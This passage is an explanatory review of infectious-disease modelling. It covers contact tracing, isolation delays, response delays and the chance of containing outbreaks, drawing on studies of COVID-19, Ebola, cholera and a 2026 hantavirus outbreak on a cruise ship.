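| Foot-and-mouth disease (livestock) | 1.6 | 9 days | above 38% | very little |
| Influenza | 1.5 | 5 days | so high that tracing hardly works | less than half a day |

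If tracers quarantined every traceable person before that person became infectious, the share of people they would need to be able to trace is 1 − 1/R, where R is the number in the second column. Smallpox fits this rule because its latent period is long. The share is higher for influenza because people infect others before the tracers arrive. It is lower for SARS because the time to detection varied a lot. A few people went undetected for a long time and infected many others, and backward tracing was good at finding those few.

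Iterative tracing gave tracers a day or two more for the first three infections, but probably did not help enough with influenza. The values in the second column are assumptions made for comparison, all above 1 and below published values of R0, so the ranking of the infections is more reliable than the exact shares.

Once tracers have found a contact, they must either quarantine the person or monitor them for symptoms. Peak, Childs and colleagues (2017) simulated both measures for seven diseases in *Comparing nonpharmaceutical interventions for containing emerging epidemics*. In their "high performance" setting, tracers find 90% of contacts, usually within a day, and isolation prevents 90% of transmission. Either measure controlled Ebola and MERS, only quarantine controlled hepatitis A, and neither controlled pertussis (whooping cough). The reproduction number was at least 65% lower under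 quarantine than under monitoring for influenza A and hepatitis A, but less than 10% lower for pertussis.

The MERS result shows little, because the R0 used in the model was about 0.95, already below 1. The Ebola result matters more, because monitoring costs much less than quarantine and people accept it more easily. But that result depends on isolating contacts within about half a day of their first symptoms, and tracers in the 2026 Congo outbreak had far more difficulty than this assumes.

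In *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing* (2020), Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues worked out which combinations of isolation and tracing would stop the COVID-19 epidemic from growing. They estimated an R0 of 2.0 from the early growth in China. People who had not yet developed symptoms accounted for 0.9 of this, people with symptoms for 0.8, and contaminated surroundings and people who never developed symptoms for the rest. Perfect isolation at the first symptom would therefore leave about 1.2, and tracing would have to bring that below 1. In their model, some combinations of isolation and tracing were enough if both happened immediately, but not with the delays of manual tracing.

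Their calculation leaves out the further tracing that starts from traced contacts, which makes it pessimistic. But it is also optimistic, because the epidemic was growing faster in western Europe. If the faster growth meant a higher R0, they thought isolation and tracing would be enough only with near-universal use of a tracing app and near-perfect compliance.

James, Plank and colleagues (2021), in *Successful contact tracing systems for COVID-19 rely on effective quarantine and isolation*, measured the effect of slow tracing more directly. They used a branching process with the delays of 93 cases in New Zealand, and assumed that 35% of transmission from people who develop symptoms happens before the symptoms begin. They varied the average time from a positive test to reaching the contacts between zero and six days. Beyond about five days, the share of contacts that tracers reached hardly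 mattered, and beyond six, tracing made very little difference, because most of the infected contacts had already come forward on their own. The six days don't include the wait for a test and its result. The finding also depends on the assumption that everyone with symptoms eventually gets a test. Where many people never do, slow tracing would still find some of them, as in the bottom row of the earlier table of Rc values.

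James and colleagues also found that quarantine has to be effective as well as quick. Immediate quarantine that halved transmission was no more effective than perfect quarantine started two to three days after the test result. Tracing half of all contacts with perfect quarantine and isolation was much better than tracing all of them when both measures only halved transmission. This is because isolation also applies to cases that tracers never find, so its quality affects many more people. Some models treat these two situations as the same.

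Isolation and tracing together cut the reproduction number by 60% at best, and by about 40% with ordinary imperfections. An R0 of 2.5 would therefore fall to an Rc of 1.0 or 1.5. Even the best system would only just reach the threshold of 1 without some reduction in people's everyday contacts.

A health department may also misjudge its performance if it relies on the share of cases already in quarantine when they fall ill. In James and colleagues' model, that share fell as isolation improved, because good isolation prevents the later infections from each case and the early ones that remain are the hardest to trace in time. They recommend measuring the share of infected contacts who go into quarantine or isolation within four days of their infector. In New Zealand this was between 56% and 72%, which in the model corresponds to a 30% to 45% cut in the reproduction number. The country was under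 stay-at-home orders at the time, so its tracers had unusually few contacts to find.

### Memory, cooperation and needless quarantine

The main argument against relying on tracing is that cases forget some of the people they met and never knew others. Keeling, Hollingsworth and Read (2020), in *Efficacy of contact tracing for the containment of the 2019 novel coronavirus*, used a survey of the social encounters of more than 5,800 people to estimate how many infections tracers would miss. They predicted that under effective tracing fewer than one case in six would cause any untraced infection. That is encouraging, but tracing has to meet many conditions to be effective, and each untraced infection can start a new chain of transmission.

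Forgetting harms backward tracing most, because it relies on cases remembering contacts from before they felt ill. In a model by Fyles and colleagues, asking cases about each extra day before their symptoms began slowed the epidemic further, up to about eight to ten days. The gain almost disappeared when the chance of remembering a contact fell by 10% for each day that had passed. Fyles and colleagues based the 10% on contact tracers' experience because they lacked better evidence.

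Raymenants, Geenen and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical evidence on the efficiency of backward contact tracing in COVID-19*, report on a programme that put the idea into practice among university students in Leuven, Belgium. Asking students about their contacts over the seven days before symptoms or diagnosis, instead of two, identified 49% more contacts and 42% more infected ones, so the students evidently remembered enough to make the longer window useful. But the additional infected contacts were on average 1.8 days further into their infections than the others when the first case took a test, and had 28% less of their transmission still ahead of them. The study did not measure how many infections the longer window prevented, but the increase should therefore be rather smaller than 42%.

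*The value of manual backward contact tracing to control COVID-19 in practice*, a Dutch pilot study from early 2021, found no added value. Fraser, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Added value of backward contact tracing for COVID-19*, replied that the Netherlands was then in almost total lockdown, and that more than half of the possible sources whom cases named were already registered as cases. This seems a fair objection, since there were fewer hidden clusters to find with bars and restaurants closed. Backward tracing also takes more work than forward tracing, and *Time-varying overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 transmission*, based on detailed tracing in a Japanese prefecture, reports that it may not be feasible when cases surge.

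Poor adherence may be a bigger problem than poor memory. Fyles and colleagues cite a British survey from May 2020 in which almost three-quarters of people with symptoms in their household had left the house in the previous 24 hours, against the rules. According to *Contact tracing is an imperfect tool for controlling COVID-19 transmission*, poor adherence was probably the main reason tracing disappointed in the UK, and even a well-run programme with good adherence would lower R by only about 10% to 15%. James and colleagues' figure of 60% is much higher partly because it includes the effect of isolating people who come forward by themselves. Both groups conclude that practical support for people who have to stay at home, including money, is part of the solution.

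Most people in quarantine are not infected. In Leuven, 17% of contacts from the usual two-day window tested positive, so about five in six did not. Peak and colleagues suggest judging quarantine by how many contacts must be quarantined to prevent one more case than monitoring would. They calculate this as 1 divided by the difference between the reproduction numbers under monitoring and quarantine. If R is 0.8 with monitoring and 0.6 with quarantine, five contacts must be quarantined to prevent one more case. If those five are infected contacts and only one contact in six is infected, about thirty people must be quarantined. Hameni Nkwayep, Arino and Tchepmo Djomegni (2026), in *A model with exposure in the epidemiological sense*, criticise models that confine only infected contacts, because these overstate the benefit for each person confined. Testing shortens quarantine for people who aren't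 infected, and nobody needs to be quarantined where monitoring is enough.

### Tracing by household and by phone

One reply to these objections is to trace households instead of individuals. Fyles and colleagues built a branching process to examine this approach. In their model, the infection enters a household once, spreads among the people living there, and passes from them to new households. When health workers identify one infected member, the whole household quarantines and tracers ask every member about their contacts. People rarely forget to name those they live with. A household with several infections is also more likely to be detected than a single infected person. If each infected person has a 30% chance of reporting symptoms, there is a 66% chance that at least one of three infected people in a household will report them.

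Fyles and colleagues modelled an epidemic that grew at a rate of 0.22 a day without any measures, doubling about every three days. When tracers waited for a positive test, individual tracing lowered the growth rate by about 0.02 a day. Household tracing lowered it more, and by about 0.05 if it began as soon as someone reported symptoms. Without any tracing, people would have had to cut their contacts outside the home by about 70% to stop the epidemic growing. With household tracing from the first reported symptoms, a cut of less than 50% was enough in some but not all simulations.

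The study also simulated outbreaks from a single infection, with household tracing and perfect adherence. When contacts stayed near the levels of the first British lockdown, every outbreak died out. When schools reopened fully and most leisure and much work resumed, 57% died out, including 21% in which the first case infected nobody, and the other 43% grew out of control. Extinction was sometimes slow, and the study warns that it could take months or years. Immediately tracing the contacts of contacts also helped, particularly when test results were slow, but the benefit vanished when some households ignored quarantine.

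The other option is an app that records which phones have been near each other. It doesn't rely on people's memories and can alert contacts as soon as a test comes back positive, but it works only if both people have it. Ferretti and colleagues calculate its efficacy by squaring the share of people who use it, then multiplying by the probability that the app registers an infectious contact and by the reduction in that contact's transmission after an alert. The squared share is 36% if 60% of people use the app, and 1% if 10% do. Fyles and colleagues counted 30 countries with uptake data for September 2020, and uptake was below 10% in 19 of them.

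England and Wales did better. *Comparative effectiveness of contact tracing interventions*, a systematic review, reports two estimates of how many cases the National Health Service app prevented there between late September and the end of December 2020: 284,000 from a model and 594,000 from a statistical comparison. That is about one case prevented for each user who tested positive and agreed to notify contacts. The benefit was large, though England and Wales still had a severe epidemic that winter.

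### A spreadsheet error and other evidence

The effect of tracing is difficult to measure because governments usually introduce it along with other restrictions. *Effectiveness of testing, contact tracing and isolation interventions*, another systematic review, describes a study of 313 Chinese cities in which stricter tracing was associated with fewer new cases, both at the same time and one and two weeks later. Tracing can't prevent cases that have already happened, so the immediate association must reflect either earlier strictness or something else the strict cities were doing.

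An accident in England gave researchers something closer to an experiment. Fetzer and Graeber (2020) report in *Does Contact Tracing Work?* that 15,841 COVID-19 cases, about 15% to 20% of all cases at the time, reached the tracing system late between 25 September and 2 October 2020. They attribute the delay to an Excel spreadsheet that had run out of rows and cut off the rest of the data. Because chance largely determined which places had more late referrals, the researchers could compare what happened afterwards in places with more and fewer of them.

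The failure was associated with more than 125,000 additional infections and over 1,500 additional deaths, an estimate Fetzer and Graeber call conservative. That is about eight infections for each late referral, which is plausible because the total includes later generations of infection. If R is 1.2, one extra infection becomes more than seven in total over five generations. The estimate depends on the affected places being otherwise similar to the rest, but it is strong evidence that prompt tracing prevented infections, even in a programme as flawed as the British one.

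However, *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a rapid review, rates the British evidence on tracing as inconclusive. Twelve of its thirteen studies were models, all of which found a modest benefit if tracing was well run and people cooperated. The thirteenth was a natural experiment on a failure of the tracing system, and the review describes its findings as inconsistent with the models. This is probably Fetzer and Graeber's study, which found more infections after tracing failed. If so, the description is puzzling, because the models would predict that result.

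## The response delay: how a head start lowers the chance of containment

Health workers can't isolate or trace anybody until they know an infection has arrived. The response delay is the time from the first infection in a place to the start of organised control there. It happens once and determines how many people are already infected when control begins, whereas the isolation delay recurs with every case and helps to set Rc. A health department can isolate every patient it knows of quickly and still have started control weeks after the first infection.

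### Spread that nobody has noticed

If health workers detect each case with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that they miss all of the first n cases is (1 − p)^n. If p is 10%, they miss the first ten cases 35% of the time and the first twenty 12% of the time. On average, the first case they detect is the tenth.

The outbreak also keeps growing while the first detected patient develops symptoms, sees a doctor and waits for a test result. *In the long shadow of our best intentions*, a study of school reopening during the COVID-19 pandemic, models an outbreak with an R0 of 2.5 in a school of 1,000. More than 10 people are already infected when the school learns of its first case, and more than 80 when it learns of its tenth.

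The assumption of independence is optimistic, because doctors often miss early cases for a shared reason. In Guinea in 2014, a hospital diagnosed cholera in seven patients who probably had Ebola as well. Less than a week before laboratories identified Ebola, the World Health Organization (WHO) still presumed that other early cases were Lassa fever. Suppose that p is 20% in half of all districts and zero in the other half, where nobody can test for the disease. The average is still 10%, but the chance of missing twenty cases in a row rises from 12% to 51%.

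By the time someone notices an outbreak, it has usually passed the stage when it was most likely to die out. In the earlier example, with an R of 2.5 and a k of 0.16, 21% of introductions establish themselves if nobody intervenes. With a p of 10%, about two-thirds of introductions die out unnoticed, and about 63% of those that health workers notice would go on to establish themselves. The 79% chance of dying out therefore applies to a traveller who has just landed and is far too high for an outbreak that has just been noticed.

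Outbreaks that survive also tend to grow unusually fast at first. Czuppon, Schertzer and colleagues (2021), in *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics*, calculated that the initial transmission rate in these outbreaks is the normal rate multiplied by 1 plus the extinction probability. With an R of 1.5 and a Poisson-distributed number of secondary cases, the initial rate is 42% higher than normal. The excess fades as the outbreak grows, but an estimate of R0 from the first few weeks of a surviving outbreak is likely to be too high.

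The same study shows how long a head start can be when detection is difficult. The Alpha variant of the COVID-19 virus could be recognised only by sequencing its genome. The researchers assumed that Britain detected 25% of infections and sequenced 4.2% of those, or about 1% overall, so the first infection to be sequenced would on average be about the 95th. They estimated that Alpha had appeared in the country in early August 2020, more than a month before the first sample in which it was found, which dated from 20 September.

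Estimates of how long an outbreak spread undetected, and how many cases were missed, depend heavily on how many introductions started it. *Combining genomics and epidemiology to investigate a zoonotic outbreak of rabies* reconstructs the spread of rabies on Tablas Island in the Philippines. If one cluster came from a single introduction, that introduction went undetected for 429 days, with a median of 149 undetected cases. If the cluster came from two, they went undetected for 6 and 121 days, with medians of 1 and 20 cases.

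### The chance of containment when control starts at time T

Let N(T) be the number of active cases when control starts, after a response delay of T, and let qc be the probability that a chain starting from one of them dies out under control. If there are n active cases, all of their chains die out with probability qc^n, by the same reasoning as for q^n. N(T) varies between outbreaks, so the chance of containment is the average of qc^N(T) across outbreaks.

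That average has an exact formula in the linear birth-death process, a simple continuous-time model of growth. Each active case infects new people at a constant rate a and stops being infectious at a constant rate b. *Calculation of Epidemic First Passage and Peak Time Probability Distributions* (Curran-Sebastian, Pellis and colleagues, 2023) uses this model for the early spread of an infection.

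Let G be the chance of containment for an outbreak that starts with one case. In the first short interval dt, the case infects somebody with probability a·dt. There are then two independent chains, and both must end, which has probability G². With probability b·dt the case recovers first, and containment is certain. Otherwise nothing changes. Adding up these possibilities gives

dG/dT = aG² − (a + b)G + b

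If control starts immediately, G is simply qc. Solving the equation from that starting point, and writing s for qc, gives

G = [b(1 − s) − (b − as)e^(−(a−b)T)] / [a(1 − s) − (b − as)e^(−(a−b)T)]

If N0 people are infected at the start, the chance of containment is G^N0. The ratio a/b is R0, and 1/b is the average time a case stays infectious without control. Before the response, active cases grow at rate a − b. In this model, qc is 1/Rc if Rc is above 1, and 1 otherwise.

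Suppose a case infects one person every four days (a = 0.25) and stays infectious for ten days on average (b = 0.1). Then R0 is 2.5, and the number of active cases doubles about every 4.6 days. Control halves the infectious time to five days, so Rc is 1.25 and qc is 0.8.

| Response delay | Outbreak already over | Average active cases if it isn't | Chance of containment if it isn't | Chance of containment overall | Chance with five starters |
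|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 | 80% | 80% | 33% |
| 7 days | 30% | 4 | 49% | 65% | 11% |
| 14 days | 37% | 13 | 24% | 52% | 4% |
| 21 days | 39% | 38 | 9% | 45% | 2% |
| 28 days | 40% | 110 | 3% | 42% | 1% |

The overall chance of containing an outbreak that starts with one case never falls below 40%, because 40% of such outbreaks die out without any help. A department that always arrived a month late could therefore report that 42% of introductions ended in containment, even though almost all of those outbreaks would have died out anyway. For an outbreak still going when the department arrives, the chance of containment falls from 80% to 3% as the delay grows.

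If an outbreak is still active after 14 days, the chance of containing it is 24%. Putting the average number of active cases, 13, into qc^N gives 0.8¹³, or between 5% and 6%. This is too low because a few outbreaks grow very large and pull up the average, while many are still small enough to stop. According to *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017), the number of active cases in a surviving outbreak follows a geometric distribution, in which one is always the most likely number.

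The formula is only a guide. Its constant rates fix k at 1 and imply that someone who has been infectious for nine days will infect as many more people, on average, as someone who became infectious today. The model also omits people who are still incubating the infection, although they belong in N in a real outbreak. It treats T as a fixed date, but large outbreaks usually attract attention sooner than small ones.

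### When control leaves Rc above 1

If Rc stays above 1, every additional active case lowers the chance of containment, and each doubling of the number of active cases, N, squares it, since qc^(2N) = (qc^N)². With a qc of 0.8, the chance is 33% with five active cases, 11% with ten and about 1% with twenty. One doubling lowers a 99% chance only to 98%, but it lowers a 30% chance to 9%, so a delay of a few days matters much less to a department that starts with a very good chance.

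The chance of containment falls to one-half when there are ln 2 / ln(1/qc) active cases. In the birth-death model, this is about 3 cases if Rc is 1.25 and about 14 if Rc is 1.05. The number is higher when transmission is uneven. At an Rc of 1.5, it is less than two in the birth-death model, but six or seven if k is 0.16, for which qc is about 90%.

In this regime, a small improvement in isolation can raise the chance of containment almost as much as a much earlier start. Suppose the department in the table starts after 14 days and finds the outbreak still going. Starting a week earlier would have raised its chance of containment from 24% to 49%. If it instead keeps the 14-day delay but cuts the average infectious time under control from 5 days to 4.4, Rc falls to 1.1 and the chance rises to 44%. If it can cut that time to 4 days, Rc falls to 1 and the outbreak is certain to end.

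### When control brings Rc below 1

In the model, an outbreak is certain to die out when Rc is below 1, so delay can't change the chance of containment. Delay still matters because people fall ill in the meantime, and because the department may not be able to keep Rc below 1 with so many cases.

Once the response begins, each active case leads to Rc/(1 − Rc) further infections on average. Suppose control in the example cuts the infectious time to 3.2 days, which makes Rc 0.8. Each active case then leads to four more infections. If the response starts on day 14, when there are 13 active cases, about 52 more infections will follow. If it starts on day 28, when there are 110, about 440 will follow. The later outbreak also takes longer to end. Cases grow by about 15% a day before the response and shrink by about 6% a day after it, so once there are many cases, each day of delay means control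 must last about 2.4 days longer.

An outbreak's end date is hard to predict even when control is certain to end it. Curran-Sebastian, Andersen and Bhatt (2024), in *Modelling the Stochastic Importation Dynamics and Establishment of Novel Pathogenic Strains*, modelled an outbreak with an R0 of 1.5 and parameters based on COVID-19. If control started on day 30 and cut R to 0.6, the chance that the outbreak had ended passed 95% on day 64. If control cut R only to 0.9, it passed 95% on day 113. When control started on day 60 and cut R to 0.75, the average outbreak ended on day 117, but the 95% range ran from day 80 to day 156. A response planned to last only until the average end date would be too short about half the time.

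The promise of extinction at any size also assumes that control works as well for the thousandth case as for the first. Tracers have a limited number of hours. Suppose a team can fully trace 20 new cases a week, and that each of these infects 0.8 people on average. Cases beyond the limit still go into isolation when they come forward, but nobody traces their contacts, and they infect 1.5 people each. These values are close to those for good tracing and for isolation alone in the earlier example. Let a generation last one week. If there are x new cases this week and x is above 20, next week there will be

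20 × 0.8 + (x − 20) × 1.5

This is smaller than x only if x is below 28. More generally, a team that can trace C cases a week loses control when the number of new cases a week exceeds C(Ru − Rc)/(Ru − 1), where Ru is the reproduction number of the cases it can't trace.

Before the response, with an R0 of 2.5, weekly cases might rise from 5 to about 12 and then to about 31. If the team starts work in the week with 12 new cases, weekly cases then fall to about 10, 8 and 6, and the outbreak fades away. If it starts one week later, they rise to about 33, 35, 39, 44 and 53. The team, its methods and the infection are the same, but with the later start the average reproduction number begins at 1.05 and moves towards 1.5 as the share of untraced cases grows.

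Reinforcements can restore control, but more are needed the later they arrive. In the first week, the late team would regain control if it could trace 23 cases a week instead of 20. Five weeks later, it would need to trace 38. A real team would probably deteriorate more gradually, calling contacts later and asking fewer questions, so Rc would begin to rise before the team reached its formal limit. If an outbreak is already near that limit, a few extra cases by chance in one week can push it over. In the 2026 Congo outbreak, responders already faced 246 suspected cases on the day of the declaration, according to Rossow, McHale and colleagues (2026) in *Notes from the Field*.

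It is difficult to determine how large an outbreak can grow before responders can no longer contain it. In *Early detection of cholera epidemics to support control in fragile states*, Ratnayake, Finger and colleagues (2020) treated 20 cases as the largest cholera outbreak that responders might still contain, but acknowledged that this threshold was arbitrary. They collected dates for 76 outbreaks between 2008 and 2019 and found a median of 10 days from the first known patient's symptoms to the first control measure, with delays of 70 days or more in Uganda, Chad and Yemen. The 10-day median relies partly on assumed dates, because two-thirds of the outbreaks had no recorded date for the first symptoms. The median of 6 days from the first patient's arrival at a clinic to the response is more reliable.

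In the paper's simulation, an outbreak that began with three cases had about a 7% chance of reaching 20 cases after a 10-day delay and a 32% chance after 30 days. These figures look much too low for the inputs. If each case infects 2.5 people and a generation lasts five days, three cases should lead to about 1,200 within 30 days, but the paper reports a median of 18. A month's delay would do far more harm than the paper estimates, unless something other than the official response slowed the outbreak.

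### Late detection and the size of Ebola outbreaks

*Delayed recognition of Ebola virus disease* (Matson, Chertow and Munster, 2020) compared the delay in detection with the duration and size of all 17 outbreaks of the Zaire species then known, from 1976 onwards. A median of 44 days passed between the suspected first case and the first case that health authorities recognised. The median outbreak lasted 118 days and had 60 cases.

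Outbreaks with longer delays tended to last longer and have more cases. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.56 between delay and duration (p = 0.02) and 0.77 between delay and total cases (p = 0.0004). The correlation with duration arises partly because duration includes the delay, so an outbreak that nobody notices for 90 days must last at least 90 days. Total cases also include those that occurred before detection, but those cases are part of the harm caused by the delay.

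Outbreaks with nearly the same delay could differ greatly in size. The first known outbreak, at Yambuku in 1976, took 48 days to identify and had 318 cases, while the one at Likati in 2017 took 45 days and had 8. The delay was 90 days in a 2007 outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 86 days in West Africa in 2013 and 2014. The West African epidemic reached nearly 30,000 cases, while no earlier outbreak had more than 318.

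Matson and colleagues interpret the correlation as causal, because undetected chains keep growing and later control therefore means more infections. This must be true to some extent. But a district without a laboratory, passable roads or people's trust will probably both detect an outbreak late and respond to it badly. In the model's terms, places with a large N(T) also tend to have a high Rc, and the correlation combines the effects of both. In the eastern Congo outbreak that began in 2018, the delay was 92 days, but armed conflict and distrust of the health authorities would have made control difficult even after a prompt start.

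*The geography of waiting* (Ugwu, Ugwu and colleagues, 2026) attributes detection delays mainly to missing infrastructure. In Uganda's 2022 outbreak, which went unrecognised for about six weeks, 26 of 43 early patients had first gone to private clinics with poor links to the national surveillance system. The paper also compares four recent outbreaks of Ebola and related viruses. Two with delays of 19 and 25 days had 66 and 64 cases respectively, one with a 43-day delay had 164, and the West African outbreak, with an 85-day delay, had 28,616. As the paper acknowledges, four outbreaks are too few to establish a relationship, and the comparison does not separate the effect of late detection from that of a weak response.

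The speed of an outbreak may also affect how soon anybody responds. *Ebola virus disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 1976-2014*, which covers 996 cases, reports that outbreaks with an initial R above 3 came under control rapidly, whereas those with a lower R lasted longer and were generally larger. A London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine news release on the same study, *Early hospitalisation key to survival for Ebola victims*, adds that responses to slower epidemics were also slower. A slow outbreak produces fewer alarming signs each week, so it could be detected late and last a long time even if the delay did no harm. The release also notes that nearly all the epidemics were in decline before outside intervention. Local people may have changed their behaviour first, which would make the date of the official response a poor measure of when control began.

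Comparing outbreaks within one country removes some of these differences. *Decreased Ebola Transmission after Rapid Response to Outbreaks in Remote Areas, Liberia* (Lindblade, Kateh and colleagues, 2015) covers nine rural outbreaks in the second half of 2014, all with the same virus and the same health ministry. Delays before intervention ranged from 9 to 58 days. Rank correlations calculated from the paper's figures are 0.93 between delay and outbreak duration but only 0.42 between delay and number of cases, and the latter could easily be chance with nine outbreaks. One community had 28 cases despite a delay of only 14 days. Another had just 4 cases, though intervention took 24 days. Its outbreak lasted a week, so it apparently ended without outside help.

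The fall in transmission after teams arrived is stronger evidence. Across nine outbreaks, people who fell ill before intervention infected 1.7 others on average, and those who fell ill afterwards infected 0.1. Villagers had begun to avoid traditional burials and keep their distance from one another, which probably accounts for some of this 94% drop, but a drop that large is hard to explain if the response did nothing. Starting earlier would have prevented at least some of the infections that came before it, so late detection very likely causes some of the difference in outbreak size that Matson and colleagues found. It is unclear how much, but a country that bought faster tests without improving its ability to isolate patients should expect a smaller benefit than one would predict from the correlation of 0.77.

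### An unknown number at the start

To use the formula G^N0, investigators also need to know how many people were infected at the start, which they may never learn. In April 2026, an outbreak of Andes virus, a hantavirus that can pass between people, began aboard the cruise ship MV Hondius. It caused 13 cases and three deaths among 149 passengers and crew before WHO declared it over on 2 July. One person fell ill on day 5 of the voyage. The shortest known incubation period is about a week, so that person was probably infected before boarding. Because incubation can last up to 39 days, others may also have been infected before boarding.

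In *Stochastic Scenario Analysis of Andes Virus Outbreak aboard MV Hondius Cruise Ship*, Subedi, Karami and colleagues (2026) simulated several ways the outbreak could have started. The scenario with two silently infected people at boarding most often produced at least 13 cases, but did so in only 11.6% of runs. A separate fit to the weekly case counts favoured three infected people at boarding. Starting with more infected people always makes a large outbreak more likely, as the paper notes, so this is weak evidence of how many there were.

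R0 is hard to estimate separately from the number of people infected at boarding, because a few more infections before boarding can explain the same cases with less transmission on the ship. *Modeling the Impact of Exposed Cases in a Hantavirus Outbreak* (Cui, 2026) estimated an R0 of 2.76 from the reports up to 7 May, with a narrow range of 2.52 to 2.99. Subedi and colleagues, who let the number infected at boarding vary, could hardly narrow down R0 at all.

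They also found that cutting the reproduction number from 2.12 to 0.96 on day 35 did not clearly change the chance of an outbreak of five or more cases. They suggest that many of the later cases were already incubating by then, which is plausible. But the simulation ended on day 45, only ten days after the cut, which is too soon to judge a measure against an infection that takes about 18 days to show symptoms.

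## The early COVID-19 model and what happened next

In early February 2020, health departments outside China were preparing for an infection they knew little about. Nearly all of the 24,550 confirmed COVID-19 cases were in China, with just over 190 elsewhere, and nobody had established how often people passed the virus on before they had symptoms. Hellewell and colleagues therefore simulated outbreaks with a branching process, using a range of assumptions, to see when isolation and contact tracing alone could end an outbreak.

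| Setting | Values tried | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Cases at the start | 5, 20 or 40 | 20 |
| R0 | 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Dispersion (k) | 0.16, and 2 as a check | 0.16 |
| Mean isolation delay | 3.8 or 9.1 days | 3.8 days |
| Transmission before symptoms | under 1%, 15% or 30% | 15% |
| Silent infections | none or 10% | none |
| Contacts traced | 0% to 100%, in steps of 20 points | varied |

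The short delay came from the later part of the 2003 SARS outbreak and the long one from the first weeks in Wuhan. The team ran each combination 1,000 times, which is enough to estimate a result such as 89% to within about two percentage points. A run counted as controlled if it had no new infections between weeks 12 and 16, and as a failure if it reached 5,000 cases.

### One case through the simulation

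The paper illustrates the algorithm with a small group of people. The names and dates here are invented to make the example easier to follow. Ana catches the infection on day 0. The computer draws an incubation period of five days and an isolation delay of four, so she falls ill on day 5 and goes into isolation on day 9. It also draws three as the number of people she could infect, and days 6, 8 and 10 as the dates. Ana infects Ben on day 6 and Cleo on day 8, but the third infection never happens because she is in isolation by day 10.

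The computer then uses the tracing probability to draw at random whether tracers find each of them. They find Ben, who falls ill on day 10 and isolates at once. He could have infected people on days 11 and 13, but infects nobody. Tracers miss Cleo, who falls ill on day 14 and isolates three days later, after infecting people on days 13, 15 and 16. If tracers had found her, she would have isolated on day 14 and infected only the person on day 13. The computer repeats these steps for every new case. In runs with silent infection, silent cases never isolate and tracers find none of the people they infect, although those people can still isolate if they fall ill.

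The paper describes the incubation period as the mean of the distribution that supplies the infection dates. This can't be right, because about half of transmission would then happen before symptoms, however skewed the curve is. If the incubation period is instead the curve's location parameter, the point from which it leans to one side, the settings can produce 15% of transmission before symptoms. Almost all transmission is then over within five days of the first symptoms, and about four-fifths of it happens before isolation even with the "short" delay. By the formula for isolation, an R0 of 2.5 would fall only to about 2.0 without tracing. With the long delay, three-quarters of untraced cases isolate more than five and a half days after falling ill, by which time they would infect hardly anyone else.

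### How much tracing it took

With the baseline settings, tracing 80% of contacts controlled 89% of outbreaks. Controlling more than half of outbreaks required tracing over 70% of contacts at an R0 of 2.5 and over 90% at an R0 of 3.5. At an R0 of 1.5, tracing less than 50% was enough in most scenarios. In the appendix, Hellewell and colleagues give control rates of 100%, 87% and 40% for R0 values of 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, presumably with 80% of contacts traced.

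The number of starting cases mattered about as much as the extinction equation predicts. With five cases and no tracing, just over 40% of simulated outbreaks came under control. For an R of 2.0 and a k of 0.16, the equation gives each chain an 83% chance of dying out, and all five a 40% chance. With 40 cases, tracing 80% of contacts controlled slightly fewer than 80% of outbreaks. Forty cases are two independent groups of 20, each with an 89% chance of control, so the expected figure is 0.89², or 79%.

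With 80% tracing, the long isolation delay cut the control rate from 89% to 31%. Cleo's late isolation would have given her more time to infect others. It would also have delayed the isolation of anybody she named, because tracers in the model learn of a case's contacts only when the case goes into isolation.

Silent infection had almost as large an effect. If 10% of infections were silent, the control rate with 80% tracing fell from 89% to 37%. The drop is this large because each silent case infects 2.5 people, none of whom can be traced. A rough calculation from the model's settings puts Rc at about 0.75 without silent infection and nearly 1.2 with it. The lower figure also suggests that some of the 11% of baseline outbreaks counted as uncontrolled were shrinking but hadn't ended by week 12.

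Raising the share of transmission before symptoms from 15% to 30% also markedly lowered the chance of control, because the model isolates people only once they fall ill. With 30% of transmission before symptoms and 10% of infections silent, tracing every contact controlled only about 30% of outbreaks. The check with a k of 2, close to that of influenza, gave worse results throughout, since chains of transmission were less likely to die out by chance. At an R0 of 3.5 with 30% of transmission before symptoms, no run ended in control, even with every contact traced.

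Many of the successful responses would have been hard work, often with between 25 and 100 new symptomatic cases in the peak week. In Liberia's 2014 epidemic, people with Ebola named between 6 and 20 contacts each, so 100 cases could mean tracing 2,000 people in a week.

### Two readings of the same results

In the preprint from earlier in February, the team concluded that tracing and isolation alone were unlikely to control a new outbreak within three months in most scenarios. In the abstract of the published paper, they concluded nearly the opposite, that highly effective tracing and isolation would be enough in most scenarios. Yet the main results are the same in both versions, including the 70% and 90% tracing requirements and the falls from 89% to 31% and 37%.

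The difference comes mainly from the words "highly effective". Most of the scenarios are controllable if tracers find nearly everybody, but most are not if the tracing probability is uncertain and could be 40% as easily as 90%. The team also softened a sentence in the discussion, changing "many" to "some" in describing the plausible scenarios where isolation alone was unlikely to work. But they left the last paragraph as it was, so the published paper still ends with the claim that isolation and tracing alone are insufficient in most plausible scenarios.

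Readers have therefore cited the paper for both conclusions. *Contact tracing is an imperfect tool for controlling COVID-19 transmission*, which Hellewell co-wrote in 2021, gives the optimistic conclusion as the earlier paper's main finding. Gurdasani and Ziauddeen (2020), in *On the fallibility of simulation models in informing pandemic responses*, quoted the pessimistic one. They pointed out that this conclusion was consistent with the British government's decision on 12 March 2020 to stop testing and tracing in the community, and that the paper was part of the evidence the government had. That doesn't establish that the paper caused the decision. In a reply under the same title, Hellewell, Funk and Eggo (2020) denied that they had recommended giving up tracing, and noted that the next lines of their conclusion describe how tracing could shrink an outbreak.

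Gurdasani and Ziauddeen objected mainly to the isolation delay. South Korea and Singapore could test people and return results within a day, so the pair reran the team's code with a median delay of one day. The chance of control rose above 80% with only 30% to 60% of contacts traced. In the model, a one-day delay means that only about 40% of transmission comes before isolation if 15% comes before symptoms. Isolation alone therefore brings an R0 of 2.5 down to about 1.0, and tracing only has to reduce it slightly further.

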